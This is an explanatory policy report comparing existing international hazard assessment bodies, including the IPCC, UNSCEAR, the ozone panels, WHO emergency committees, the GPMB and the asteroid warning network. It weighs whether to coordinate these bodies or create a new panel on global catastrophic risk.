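# Coordinating existing hazard assessment bodies or creating a new panel on catastrophic risk

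## What is the choice about?

Governments get much of their scientific advice on global dangers from standing international bodies that each cover one subject. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Others cover biodiversity loss, radiation, the ozone layer, asteroids, pandemics and, most recently, artificial intelligence. No body assesses the total risk of worldwide disaster from all causes, or how one disaster might set off another. Governments could close that gap by linking the existing bodies through a small coordinating layer, with each body keeping its own mandate and experts. They could also create a standalone panel with its own experts and reports, or choose something in between.

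UN Secretary-General António Guterres put catastrophic risk on the UN's agenda in 2021 with the report *Our Common Agenda*. He wrote that nuclear weapons, new technologies, climate change and diseases that jump from animals to people had made extreme, catastrophic and even existential risks more likely in several connected areas. The report called for an effort to better define and identify those risks, but added that governments could not wait for agreed definitions before acting. It proposed a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years, drawing on thinkers and data inside and outside the UN. It also proposed an Emergency Platform, which would not be a permanent body, to bring leaders together during a complex global crisis.

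Neither proposal is a scientific panel, and the report does not settle which kind of institution should define and identify the risks. It favours a "networked" multilateralism that links existing institutions, which supports the case for coordination. But the same paragraph warns that networks do not replace core international institutions, which could equally support the case for a new panel.

### What counts as a global catastrophe

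The UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council responded to the call for definitions. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could lead to widespread disaster that governments and the private sector could not control. Such a disaster could kill at least 10% of the world's population or alter humanity's course, but recovery would remain possible. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide.

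*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) traces the short history of the 10% figure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković first set the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses. The Global Challenges Foundation changed it to 10% of the population in 2016, and Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed 25% in 2022, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply. With a world population of about 8 billion, the two percentages equal 800 million and 2 billion deaths. COVID-19 killed an estimated 6 to 20 million people, so the 10% threshold is about 40 to 130 times higher than its death toll. The highest estimate for the 1918 influenza pandemic is that it killed 5.4% of the people then alive.

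Nobody claims that these numbers are more than arbitrary. Stauffer and colleagues use 10% because it is the field's convention and indicates the scale they have in mind. Kemp's group chose 25% to separate unprecedented disasters from those that have happened before, like the Black Death. Critics add that the usual definition sets no time limit and leaves out wider damage to societies and ecosystems. The exact threshold hardly matters for a nuclear war that blocks out sunlight, but it matters a good deal for a slow hazard, or one whose worst plausible toll lies between the two thresholds, because a panel's mandate would have to include or exclude it.

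Loose definitions also make estimates hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from volcanoes at 1 in 10,000 this century. Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption as high as 1 in 6. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since an eruption can threaten civilisation without ending it, although Sundaram and Mani present the gap as a case of underestimation.

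A hazard is a process, event or activity that can cause harm, such as an eruption, a pathogen or a weapon. A vulnerability is a condition that makes people or systems more likely to suffer when a hazard strikes. Shahar Avin and colleagues, whose work Sundaram and Mani summarise, use an asteroid to show how the two combine. The impact becomes a global catastrophe if nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid, dust spreads over a large area, and the loss of sunlight then disrupts food production. Astronomers can assess the asteroid, but assessing the food system requires other experts. The food system would matter just as much after a large eruption or a nuclear war.

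The choice between coordinating existing bodies and creating a new panel concerns only assessment, in which experts make an organised judgement of existing research for decision-makers. Research, monitoring and emergency response are separate tasks. With volcanoes, for example, geologists do research when they date old ash layers, an observatory monitors a crater and raises the alert level, and the authorities respond by moving people out. Assessors read the geologists' published work and tell governments how often large eruptions occur, how they would affect harvests, and how certain these conclusions are.

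### How the IPCC makes an assessment

The IPCC has become the usual model for new assessment bodies. Its 195 member governments meet in plenary about twice a year, and its secretariat has about 15 people. Three working groups, each led by an elected bureau of experts, cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and the reduction of emissions. The IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013) set out the steps for a report, and Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* describes how they work in practice.

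1. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations and bureau members nominate the participants. The plenary then decides whether to prepare the report at all, and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the working group's bureau selects them, with an eye to the range of scientific views, region, gender and previous IPCC experience. Two authors lead each chapter, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The IPCC does not pay authors for their time.
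3. The authors write a first draft from the available literature, mostly peer-reviewed. They have to set out competing views that have significant scientific support, and to state their confidence in a standard vocabulary.
4. Outside experts review the draft, normally for eight weeks.
5. Governments and experts review a second draft, for at least eight weeks. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who are not its authors.
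6. The authors finish the report and its summary for policymakers. Governments comment on the summary in writing once more, then meet and go through it line by line.

The IPCC has different terms for different levels of endorsement. Governments "approve" a summary after discussing and agreeing every line. They only "accept" the full report as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account. "Adoption", which is done section by section, applies mainly to the longer part of the synthesis report that closes each cycle. The lead authors remain responsible for their chapters, and the rules call for consulting them to keep the summary consistent with the full report. But after acceptance, the authors may also have to adjust the chapters to fit the negotiated summary.

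This process takes years. *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2024) gives the completion dates of the six assessments so far as 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023. The gaps between them were five to seven years, except the last, which was nine. Drafting takes up only part of a cycle. Authors for the current reports took up their posts in August 2025, and *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four timetables that would deliver the three main volumes between April 2028 and July 2029.

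Governments have failed to choose among those timetables at six meetings in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). One camp wants all three volumes in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's review of collective progress on climate change. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing the volumes on impacts and on emissions cuts afterwards. Their side has substantive arguments. Back-to-back reviews strain countries with few specialists, and a compressed schedule leaves less time to fill gaps in the literature. In early December 2026 the member governments agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable decision until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Anyone who proposes a new plenary for catastrophic risk has to take such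 delays into account, because the power to commission reports also lets a plenary hold them up.

Hughes, who has studied the IPCC since 2008 through interviews, surveys and observation, argues that involving governments in a report is already a way of putting its findings to use. Officials who comment on a draft learn the science, form a national position and come to feel some ownership of the result. But governments reach decisions by consensus, so the text has to accommodate any objection that a delegation holds strongly. The chapter *Governmental approval* records that some governments have opposed even terms such as "fossil fuel" when the plenary settled an outline.

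### Panels without a plenary

Members of an independent expert panel serve as individuals. A sponsor, such as the UN General Assembly or an agency, sets the panel's mandate and receives its report, but national delegations do not negotiate the report's wording. The UN AI Panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, is an example.

The scientific advisory committees of the World Health Organization (WHO) are an older example. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* describes how WHO staff help scientists reach a consensus and present it to decision-makers, who then decide whether to accept it as authoritative. Governments therefore give or withhold consent after the experts have finished, whereas in the IPCC they give it along the way. A panel of this kind can report faster and more bluntly, but it may be that no ministry feels bound by its report.

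### Three tests of an assessment

Which arrangement is better depends on what an assessment has to achieve, and most of the literature uses three criteria for this from the work of David Cash and William Clark. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003) ask what allows knowledge to pass from scientists to decision-makers. *From regional climate models to usable information* summarizes their criteria. Information is credible if it meets the scientific community's standards of plausibility and technical adequacy. It is salient, or relevant, if it meets a need that decision-makers have. It is legitimate if the people who produced it worked fairly and without bias, and considered the values and interests of those it affects.

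The companion paper, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concludes that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they serve all three at once. *Volcano alert level systems* reports that this finding is based on more than 30 case studies. Those cases come from sustainable development, where advisers often learn within a few years whether their advice was good. Nobody gets that feedback on an unprecedented catastrophe, so credibility has to depend more on method and on the standing of the experts.

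In practice, doing better on one test can mean doing worse on another. Line-by-line approval makes a summary more legitimate to governments, and probably more relevant to them, but scientists may trust it less if they suspect that delegates bargained a finding away. An independent panel may produce excellent science, but governments that had no part in choosing its questions or authors may treat its findings as an outside opinion.

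### The range of options

The least formal option is for chairs and secretariats to talk, exchange drafts and invite each other's experts to meetings. Existing IPCC rules already let its chair and the relevant co-chairs agree to co-sponsor a workshop with another organisation without committing any money, although the proceedings must state prominently that co-sponsorship does not imply IPCC endorsement. Informal contact costs little and needs no new mandate, but it makes nobody responsible for a risk that falls between two bodies' remits.

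In a forum of chairs, the heads of the assessment bodies would meet on a fixed schedule, with a few staff to prepare the agenda. They could compare definitions and calendars, agree on common terms for uncertainty and keep a list of subjects that no body covers. They would still write their assessments separately.

Joint reports require closer coordination, because two or more bodies have to produce a single text. An intergovernmental body would need its plenary to approve the outline, schedule and budget, and also the summary if it is to carry full authority. Two such bodies would need both plenaries to agree on the same wording. A joint report by the IPCC and a panel of independent experts would raise a different difficulty, because the panel, unlike the IPCC, does not negotiate its summary with governments.

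A coordinating layer can be a forum of chairs or a programme of joint reports, and both rely on the existing bodies' experts. A hybrid adds a few experts of its own, who would leave climate projections to the IPCC and work on gaps and interactions between hazards, such as what a large eruption would do to food supplies in a decade of poor harvests.

The option furthest from coordinating existing bodies is a standalone panel, with its own mandate, experts, secretariat and reports covering many catastrophic hazards. Its founders would have to decide whether it should assess climate change and pandemics afresh or build on what other bodies have published, and whether to give it a plenary. The panel could be intergovernmental, like the IPCC, or a group of independent experts. These two versions would differ from each other in speed, cost and political weight almost as much as either would differ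 from a forum of existing bodies' chairs.

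## How do the existing hazard bodies work?

Any coordinating layer would have to connect bodies that governments and scientists built for different jobs. The UN's radiation committee spends years reviewing research, while the ozone panels write for the parties to one treaty. Pandemic committees may have only days to advise on an outbreak, and the asteroid network issues a notice when the chance of an impact passes 1%. Only the radiation committee and the ozone panels are strictly assessment bodies. The pandemic and asteroid bodies also monitor hazards and issue warnings, but governments get much of their expert advice on those hazards from them, so the coordinating layer would have to include them.

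### Radiation: a committee of states

The UN General Assembly created the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in December 1955, when nuclear powers were testing weapons in the atmosphere and other governments were worried about the fallout. In 1973 the Assembly asked it to consider radiation from all sources. The committee now covers radiation from weapons tests, medical treatment, power stations, accidents and radon gas from rocks.

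The UN General Assembly decides which states belong to UNSCEAR. The committee began with 15 member states and now has 31, according to its *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2024). That is about a sixth of the UN's membership, whereas nearly every government belongs to the IPCC. Each member state sends a delegation of scientists to a yearly session in Vienna, and the committee elects its own chair. The UN Information Service reports that about 180 scientists from 30 member states took part in the 2024 session.

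The committee normally chooses its own subjects and sets up a group of experts for each. Its evaluation of the public's exposure to radiation, which started in 2020, shows how much work this takes. The group had 57 experts from 20 member states, including four critical reviewers, and observers from bodies such as WHO. The governments of 61 countries supplied national data, which the experts combined with literature published since 2007 and data from eight other organisations. The full committee approved the result in May 2024.

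UNSCEAR estimated that the average person receives 3.0 millisieverts of radiation a year from natural sources, up from 2.4 in earlier reports. (The millisievert is a unit of dose that takes account of biological harm.) It warned that the increase does not necessarily mean people are receiving more radiation, because its methods had improved and its radon data now covered over 60% of the world's population instead of less than 40%. A government that saw only the two averages could easily have concluded that exposure had risen.

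The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), WHO, the International Labour Organization and others use UNSCEAR's findings when they write international safety standards, and national laws and regulations draw on those standards. UNSCEAR does not set safety limits itself, but through these standards its findings can affect what happens in a hospital or power station, even if the General Assembly only takes note of the report.

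A major accident can also start an assessment. After the meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, UNSCEAR began a two-year study of radiation levels and effects (Mohan and Crick, 2017, *UNSCEAR Activities Related to the 2011 Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Accident*). The resulting 2013 report used information available by the end of October 2012 (World Nuclear News, *Latest data confirms 'indiscernible' impact of Fukushima radiation*). UNSCEAR concluded that the health risks were far lower than after Chernobyl, and it did not expect a discernible increase in radiation-related illness. Some extra cancers could still occur without being statistically detectable among the much larger number that people would have developed anyway.

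The committee then checked its report against about 200 new papers, and in white papers of 2015 and 2016 it said that none significantly challenged the report, according to Mohan and Crick. In 2018 UNSCEAR decided to produce a full update covering research up to the end of 2019, which it published in March 2021. More than 30 experts from 12 member states contributed, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Japanese researchers could not be main authors and worked in a supporting group instead. The Japanese online magazine Synodos says this was to keep the report impartial.

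The conclusion hardly changed. Gillian Hirth, who chaired the committee, said that nobody had documented any harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation from the accident (UN Information Service, 2021). But Kataoka, writing for Japan's Citizens' Nuclear Information Center in *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*, called this a "unilateral assessment". Keeping Japanese scientists out of the lead group deals with one obvious conflict of interest, but it will not reassure people who distrust the committee itself.

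UNSCEAR's work is slow partly because its secretariat, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) provides, is small. The General Assembly had approved a larger budget for 2024 and two more posts, but the UN was short of cash and released only 60% of the committee's allocation for non-staff costs that year. Sixteen member states paid for their own travel to the 2024 session. By then UNSCEAR had not started three evaluations it had planned to begin between 2020 and 2024. Six governments gave money to a trust fund, but the committee called such funding neither predictable nor sustainable.

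The shortage continued in 2025. In *Effects of atomic radiation* (2025), the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution on UNSCEAR, member states acknowledged a hiring freeze and noted that the committee would finish its study of radiation and the nervous system in 2029 instead of 2027. They also encouraged it to stand ready for unplanned work after nuclear accidents, including those caused by military action. In the EEAS's *EU Statement* (2025), the European Union's delegation called it crucial to fill the vacant posts. It also saw some promise in a review, part of the UN's current UN80 reform programme, of who should service the secretariat.

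### Ozone: panels that answer to a treaty

The ozone panels have a more direct route to government action. In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which commits them to cooperate on research and monitoring but not to reduce any chemical. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 and controls substances that destroy ozone. Both treaties have 198 parties (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026), so every country that might have to act on the panels' findings can vote on the response.

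Article 6 of the Protocol requires the parties to review its control measures at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene panels of experts before they do so. Three panels now share this work:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the state of the ozone layer and the chemistry of the atmosphere.
- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the effects of ozone loss and ultraviolet radiation on people, wildlife and materials.
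- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers substitutes for the controlled chemicals, and what they cost. It has several technical committees for particular uses.

The parties endorse the panels' co-chairs, who play a large part in recruiting the other experts. Most of these experts work unpaid, and UNEP's Ozone Secretariat organises the meetings. Hundreds of scientists help write and review the science panel's main report, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), UNEP, two US agencies and the European Commission published the previous edition, WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022). Governments tell the panels what to cover at the beginning and decide what to do at the end, but they do not go through the summary line by line, as they do at the IPCC.

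For the 2026 reports, the parties asked the environmental effects panel to look closely at the latest science on ozone, ultraviolet radiation and climate, including scenarios for reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The decision, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, also encourages the panels to involve more scientists from developing countries. The panels can also raise issues without being asked. WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) explains that the science panel's co-chairs bring important new issues to the parties' meetings for discussion.

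Between the big reports, the panels answer narrower requests. In 2023 the parties asked about emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product of making another refrigerant. The science and technology panels each presented a response, according to a list of presentations from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. The same list includes a report on "critical use nominations" for the pesticide methyl bromide, which are governments' requests to keep using the chemical where they see no workable substitute. A technical committee evaluates each request, and the parties decide.

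The panels' experts also attend negotiations. At a working group of the parties in 2025, they helped delegates negotiate draft decisions, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental talks. If a delegate proposes a limit that industry cannot meet, an expert who knows the equipment can point this out before the text goes to the annual meeting of the parties. The IPCC has no close equivalent, because its authors' work ends with the report and the climate negotiations take place elsewhere.

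The treaty requires the parties to review the controls, but no rule requires them to accept a panel's findings or adopt stricter controls. They have often done so because the evidence was strong and industry could develop substitutes. Even if a panel on nuclear weapons or AI had the same procedure, governments could still decline to act.

The 2022 science assessment also shows how a body with a narrow mandate can come to assess a much wider hazard. At the parties' request, it examined stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. MyJoyOnline's *Ozone layer recovery on track to prevent a 0.5C increase* reported that this was the first time the panel had examined such technology, and that the panel warned of unintended consequences for the ozone layer. The particles can provide surfaces for reactions that destroy ozone,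 and they warm the stratosphere and change how air circulates there. The panel had good reason to study aerosol injection, since it could delay the ozone recovery that the same assessment expected within about four decades.

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024; first published in 2019) lists solar geoengineering, the group of methods that includes aerosol injection, among the hazards that international governance largely or completely neglects. The ozone panels fill a small part of this gap, because they can tell governments how the particles would affect ozone and how the resulting ultraviolet radiation would affect crops. They have no mandate to assess whether one country's spraying might start a war, or what would happen if the spraying suddenly stopped.

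Aerosol injection is on the agenda again in the 2026 assessment, along with trends in ozone-depleting chemicals and the links between ozone and climate. WMO hosted a July 2026 meeting where the science panel was to finalise the report. Because the assessments follow a four-year cycle, governments have been given a second review of aerosol injection without anyone having to argue for a new institution.

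### Pandemics: emergency advice and a board that is closing

Pandemics have no equivalent of the ozone panels. One group of experts advises WHO during outbreaks, a separate board has reported on how well the world is prepared, and a One Health panel advises on the links between human, animal and environmental health.

The rules for outbreaks are in the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among WHO's members and a few other states. When an outbreak looks serious, WHO's Director-General convenes an emergency committee, whose members come mainly from a standing roster of experts. The committee advises on whether the outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". To qualify, the outbreak must be an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The regulations don't set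 a minimum number of cases or deaths.

The Director-General of WHO makes the final decision on whether to declare an emergency. In January 2020 the committee on the new coronavirus was divided at its first meeting, and WHO did not declare an emergency until the committee met again a week later. In July 2022 the committee on mpox could not agree either, but the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency. After a declaration WHO issues temporary recommendations, for example on travel or surveillance. These lapse after three months unless WHO renews them, and governments do not have to follow them.

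An emergency committee can work within days because it considers one outbreak that has already begun. It does not estimate how likely a worse pandemic is, or what else might fail if one struck. WHO and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) in 2018 to take a longer view. Its members serve as individuals and have included former heads of government, agency leaders and health experts. WHO hosts the secretariat. In its first report, in 2019, the board warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic a few months before COVID-19 appeared.

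The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) publishes reports on its own schedule, and no treaty body has to reply to them. *Global health security hangs in the balance* (October 2025) called for a system to track threats, vulnerabilities and preparedness in real time, using social, economic and environmental data as well as health data. This is close to what a cross-hazard structure would need, but it would cover only one hazard. *A World on the Edge* (2026) examined the effects of six international health emergencies from the past decade and concluded that outbreaks are becoming more frequent and more damaging, and that the world is less able to recover from them.

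But the board itself will close in 2026, when its mandate ends, according to GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage*. In one of its last requests, it called for a permanent, independent mechanism to monitor pandemic risk, as EMJ's *79th WHA* reported from that year's World Health Assembly. The board also asked governments to complete the Pandemic Agreement and to secure money for preparedness and for the first days of a response.

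The Independent Panel, which reviewed the world's response to COVID-19 and has campaigned for reform since, has reached a similar view. Its *Improving Monitoring of Pandemic Risk, Prevention, Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2026), which reports on a survey about monitoring, credits some strong work, including the GPMB's, but describes the whole system as fragmented and underfunded, with too much self-reporting and too little independence. Countries have few incentives to comply, and little money follows when monitors find a weakness. The panel's *A World Safer* (2026), written ahead of a UN meeting on pandemics in September 2026, urges governments to use monitoring to make decisions rather than treat it as a reporting duty.

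Both groups want more monitoring, so neither is neutral on whether the world needs it. Still, the GPMB's history suggests that a good early warning does not secure a body's future. The board foresaw the most important health event of its eight-year existence, but it is shutting down without a permanent place in any treaty or agency.

### Asteroids: a warning at 1%

The asteroid bodies have the clearest rule for when to speak. Two groups began work in 2014 with the UN's endorsement, according to IFLScience's *An inside look at how humanity is dealing with the threat*. NASA chairs the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), in which observatories, institutions and individual astronomers track dangerous objects. The European Space Agency (ESA) chairs the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies consider how to deflect an asteroid. The planning group has 20 member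 agencies, and the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs acts as its secretariat, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near-Earth asteroids*.

Unlike UNSCEAR delegates, whom governments appoint, organisations and astronomers join the asteroid warning network because they can contribute, and they mostly bring their own funding. The network sends a formal notice when an asteroid has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The rule covers objects larger than about 10 metres, according to WorldAtlas.

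The network applied this rule to asteroid 2024 YR4, which a survey telescope discovered on 27 December 2024. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), issued on 29 January, put the chance of impact at 1.3%. NEODyS, an orbit service, and centres run by NASA and ESA had calculated the figure. The notice also described the corridor where the asteroid might strike, which included the eastern Pacific, northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa. The network sent the notice to the planning group and to the UN's space office, which told all member states. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, 2024 YR4 was the first asteroid to meet the criteria since the General Assembly endorsed the arrangement in a 2015 resolution.

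The network's steering committee then agreed to send its next formal notice if the probability rose above 10%, the agreed level for starting to plan on the ground, or fell below 1%, according to the meeting summary from IAWN (2025). Until then, the orbit centres would keep updating their public websites, according to a statement by IAWN to a UN committee. Governments could follow the changes without a formal alert each time the probability changed.

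The estimated impact probability was 2.1% on 12 February and peaked at 3.1%, a figure given in a UN notice reposted by Gondola. On 21 February it fell below 1%. The network waited for more observations to confirm the drop, then announced a probability of 0.004% on 24 February in IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025). The alert lasted 26 days.

The probability rose before it fell because astronomers were narrowing the range of possible paths, not because they had made a mistake. Early observations left a wide range that included the Earth. As the range narrowed, the Earth at first took up a larger share of it, so the probability went up. Further narrowing then excluded the Earth, and the probability fell. People who know this can read a rising figure calmly, but many who saw the headlines in February 2025 probably did not know it.

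A 1% chance of impact also doesn't indicate how large the disaster would be. 2024 YR4 was roughly 40 to 90 metres across, enough to devastate a city but far too small to cause a global catastrophe. According to Rhodes and Kemp, an asteroid would have to be more than 1 kilometre across to cool the whole planet directly, although they think objects above 140 metres could indirectly have catastrophic global effects. The notice of January 2025 was therefore a good test of communication, but not of how governments would handle a global catastrophe.

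Rhodes and Kemp find asteroid governance reasonably strong on detection, warning and deflection research, but weak on preparing for an impact that nobody can prevent. Preparation mostly falls to general disaster agencies. They also worry about a major partner withdrawing, because asteroid governance depends heavily on NASA-funded work. The UN's space office can forward notices but could not replace NASA-funded telescopes.

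### What could a cross-hazard structure keep?

The table sets out the differences that matter most for a wider structure.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | What starts the work | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR | Its 31 member states | Its own programme, or a major accident | Agencies that write safety standards, then national regulators |
| Ozone panels | Co-chairs and the parties to the treaty | A four-year review, or a request from the parties | The 198 parties |
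| Emergency committees | WHO's Director-General | A serious outbreak | The Director-General, then governments |
| GPMB | WHO and the World Bank | Its own schedule | Nobody has a duty to |
| Asteroid bodies | Participating observatories and space agencies | A 1% chance of impact | Space agencies and governments |

The ozone panels' greatest advantage is that the parties to the Montreal Protocol have to consider their work. No treaty covers catastrophic risk as a whole, so neither a coordinating layer nor a standalone panel could copy this directly. But a coordinating layer could use the audiences that existing bodies have. For instance, if it found that a large eruption would damage the ozone layer as well as harvests, the ozone science panel could present the ozone findings to the parties.

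A standalone panel would have to find its own audience. If it reported to the General Assembly, member states might welcome each report and do nothing else. UNSCEAR gets this response but still has influence, because the agencies that write safety standards need its numbers. The GPMB had well-known members and a much more urgent message, but no comparable group of users. Founders of a new panel would do well to name the officials who would use its reports before deciding how many experts it needs.

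Narrow questions are easier for an expert body to assess. UNSCEAR's experts can disagree about a radiation dose and still agree on what kind of evidence would settle the matter, which is harder when the question is how likely civilisation is to collapse. With a coordinating layer, the existing bodies would go on answering their own narrow questions, but no single body covers some of the worst effects. Rhodes and Kemp point out that an asteroid impact, a very large eruption and a nuclear war could all cool the planet and damage critical infrastructure. In a hybrid, a few experts could take on one question of this kind, such as how much food the world could grow after losing a given amount of sunlight. Astronomers, volcanologists and the UN's panel on the effects of nuclear war could supply the scenarios, and the answer would be useful whichever disaster happened.

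The 1% rule would not transfer as well to other hazards, because estimates of their risk differ too much. It works for asteroids because separate centres can calculate a probability from the same observations, and further observations usually settle the question. For volcanoes, Toby Ord's estimate of the risk is far below 1% and Cassidy and Mani's is far above it, partly because they define the disaster differently. Under the same rule, only Cassidy and Mani's estimate would already have triggered a warning. For AI or an engineered pathogen, whether a warning was issued could depend on which expert was consulted.

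A cross-hazard structure could use triggers that do not depend on a disputed probability. It could report on a fixed cycle, as the ozone panels do, and start extra work after a measurable event, such as an eruption above an agreed size. It could also let any member body refer a problem that crosses into another's field. The asteroid network's practice of deciding in advance when to issue its next statement is also worth copying, because it makes it harder for officials to withhold a warning or prolong one after the danger has passed.

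These rules would not help much if the existing bodies could not do their part. For example, UNSCEAR considers an evaluation of radiation and wildlife urgent but has put off deciding when to start it, so a coordinating layer that needed the evaluation would have to wait. A hybrid could commission its own short review in the meantime, but it would then be doing work that governments had assigned to UNSCEAR and failed to fund.

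## What do the existing bodies miss?

Even with full budgets, the existing bodies would leave three kinds of gaps. Some hazards, such as very large volcanic eruptions, have no assessment body. Climate change has a very large one, but critics say its reports neglect the worst outcomes. The existing bodies also miss how hazards interact. A war or an eruption can ruin harvests on other continents, but the experts who study wars or volcanoes do not study grain markets.

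Each gap suggests a different remedy. Covering a hazard that no existing body assesses would require finding experts, whereas the IPCC could cover the worst climate outcomes by changing the outlines of its reports. Only interactions between hazards clearly require people from different fields to produce work together.

### Hazards without an assessment body

Rhodes and Kemp made the widest search for gaps. They mapped the treaties, agencies, expert networks and civil society groups that deal with each of eight categories of hazard, including "unknown risks", and recorded what these arrangements covered and left out. They did the same for inequality and ecological collapse, which make societies more vulnerable to many hazards. They concluded that governance is fragmented, and that no central body has the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them.

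Volcanic risk is the clearest gap. Rhodes and Kemp give the frequency of super-eruptions as about once in 17,000 years, and that of globally catastrophic asteroid impacts as only once in several hundred thousand. Yet asteroids have a warning network and a planning group, while no global organisation has a mandate to manage volcanic risk. A voluntary association links 80 observatories in 33 countries, but countries use different alert levels, and some volcanoes have no adequate monitoring. UNESCO mentions super-eruptions in the overview of its geohazards programme, but Rhodes and Kemp found no sign that anyone in the programme works on them.

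Biological weapons are a less obvious case, because a treaty bans them. When Rhodes and Kemp wrote, that treaty had a support unit of three people and very little capacity to review new science, although biology was changing quickly. By comparison, the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban had about 500 staff and a scientific advisory board.

Their mapping covers governance, which is much broader than assessment, so a gap in governance is not always a gap in assessment. No treaty explicitly governs solar geoengineering, for example, but the ozone panels have assessed part of it. The IPCC also plans to assess how the Earth would respond to different methods of reflecting sunlight, according to its *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group I Contribution* (2026). The mapping also dates from 2019, before the UN had a panel on AI or on the effects of nuclear war.

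Among existential risks, nuclear war has had most of the UN's attention. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN Digital Library and found 97 mentions of existential risks, of which 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. The other 30 concerned either other dangers or existential risk in general. This count is a rough measure of attention and a poor measure of the quality of assessment, since an excellent report on influenza might never use the word "existential". It also predates *Our Common Agenda*, in which Guterres raised the subject with all member states.

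Stauffer and colleagues started from hazards instead of institutions. The UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR) and the International Science Council had already compiled profiles of 302 hazards, from floods to pesticides. The researchers asked experts in groups linked to UNDRR which of these could escalate into a global catastrophe, and used 254 responses. They scored each hazard by the share of respondents who thought it could. International armed conflict scored 100%, with all 26 people who gave a view agreeing that it could escalate. Flash floods scored 49%, with 38 of 77 agreeing.

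After dropping hazards with fewer than five responses, the team listed the ten with the highest agreement:

- **Geological:** volcanic gases and aerosols.
- **Biological:** deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms.
- **Technological:** nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, and failures or attacks involving internet-connected devices.
- **Social:** international armed conflict, and the environmental damage that it causes.

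The respondents also named climate change and AI as dangers that the 302 profiles did not properly cover. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that the compilers left them out because each is a collection of hazards, or because they are still emerging.

The survey measures agreement among experts, not how likely or how deadly a catastrophe would be. Under its scoring, a hazard with five yeses and no noes would rank above one with 45 yeses and five noes. It seems odd that algal blooms made the top ten and asteroid impacts did not, although the profiles include near-Earth objects. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, where two of the authors worked, paid for the survey. The finding about climate change and AI is probably more useful than the ranking, because agencies that plan from a standard list of hazards can easily overlook something that makes many of those hazards worse.

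Experts outside government already compare very different hazards. The World Academy of Art and Science keeps a chart of regular risk reports, including the World Economic Forum's annual survey of more than 900 experts. In October 2026, a commission of 37 experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* compared 17 threats to health up to 2100, from tobacco to nuclear war. It measured them all by the years of life that people lose to early death or live with disability, and counted the famine that could follow a nuclear war as well as the explosions. Nuclear war and the malicious use of AI ranked highest (Benton, 2026, *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*). Experts can therefore compare hazards without a new UN panel, but no government has to respond to the commission's comparison, and nobody has to update it.

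### Worst cases within assessed hazards

Climate change has the best-known assessment body of any hazard, the IPCC. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Climate Endgame* that the worst climate outcomes still get too little attention. If they are right, having an assessment body is not enough. None of the 14 special reports the IPCC had published by then was about extreme or catastrophic climate change. Computer searches of the text of IPCC reports had found that warming of 3°C or more appeared less often than its likelihood would justify. Over time, coverage had shifted towards warming of 2°C and below.

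The IPCC misses some extreme risks partly because it assesses existing research, which often leaves them out. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189 (9%) had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict. They blame this gap on the Paris Agreement's targets, which drew researchers towards studying warming of 1.5°C and 2°C, and on a culture of caution among climate scientists that the IPCC's consensus process can reinforce.

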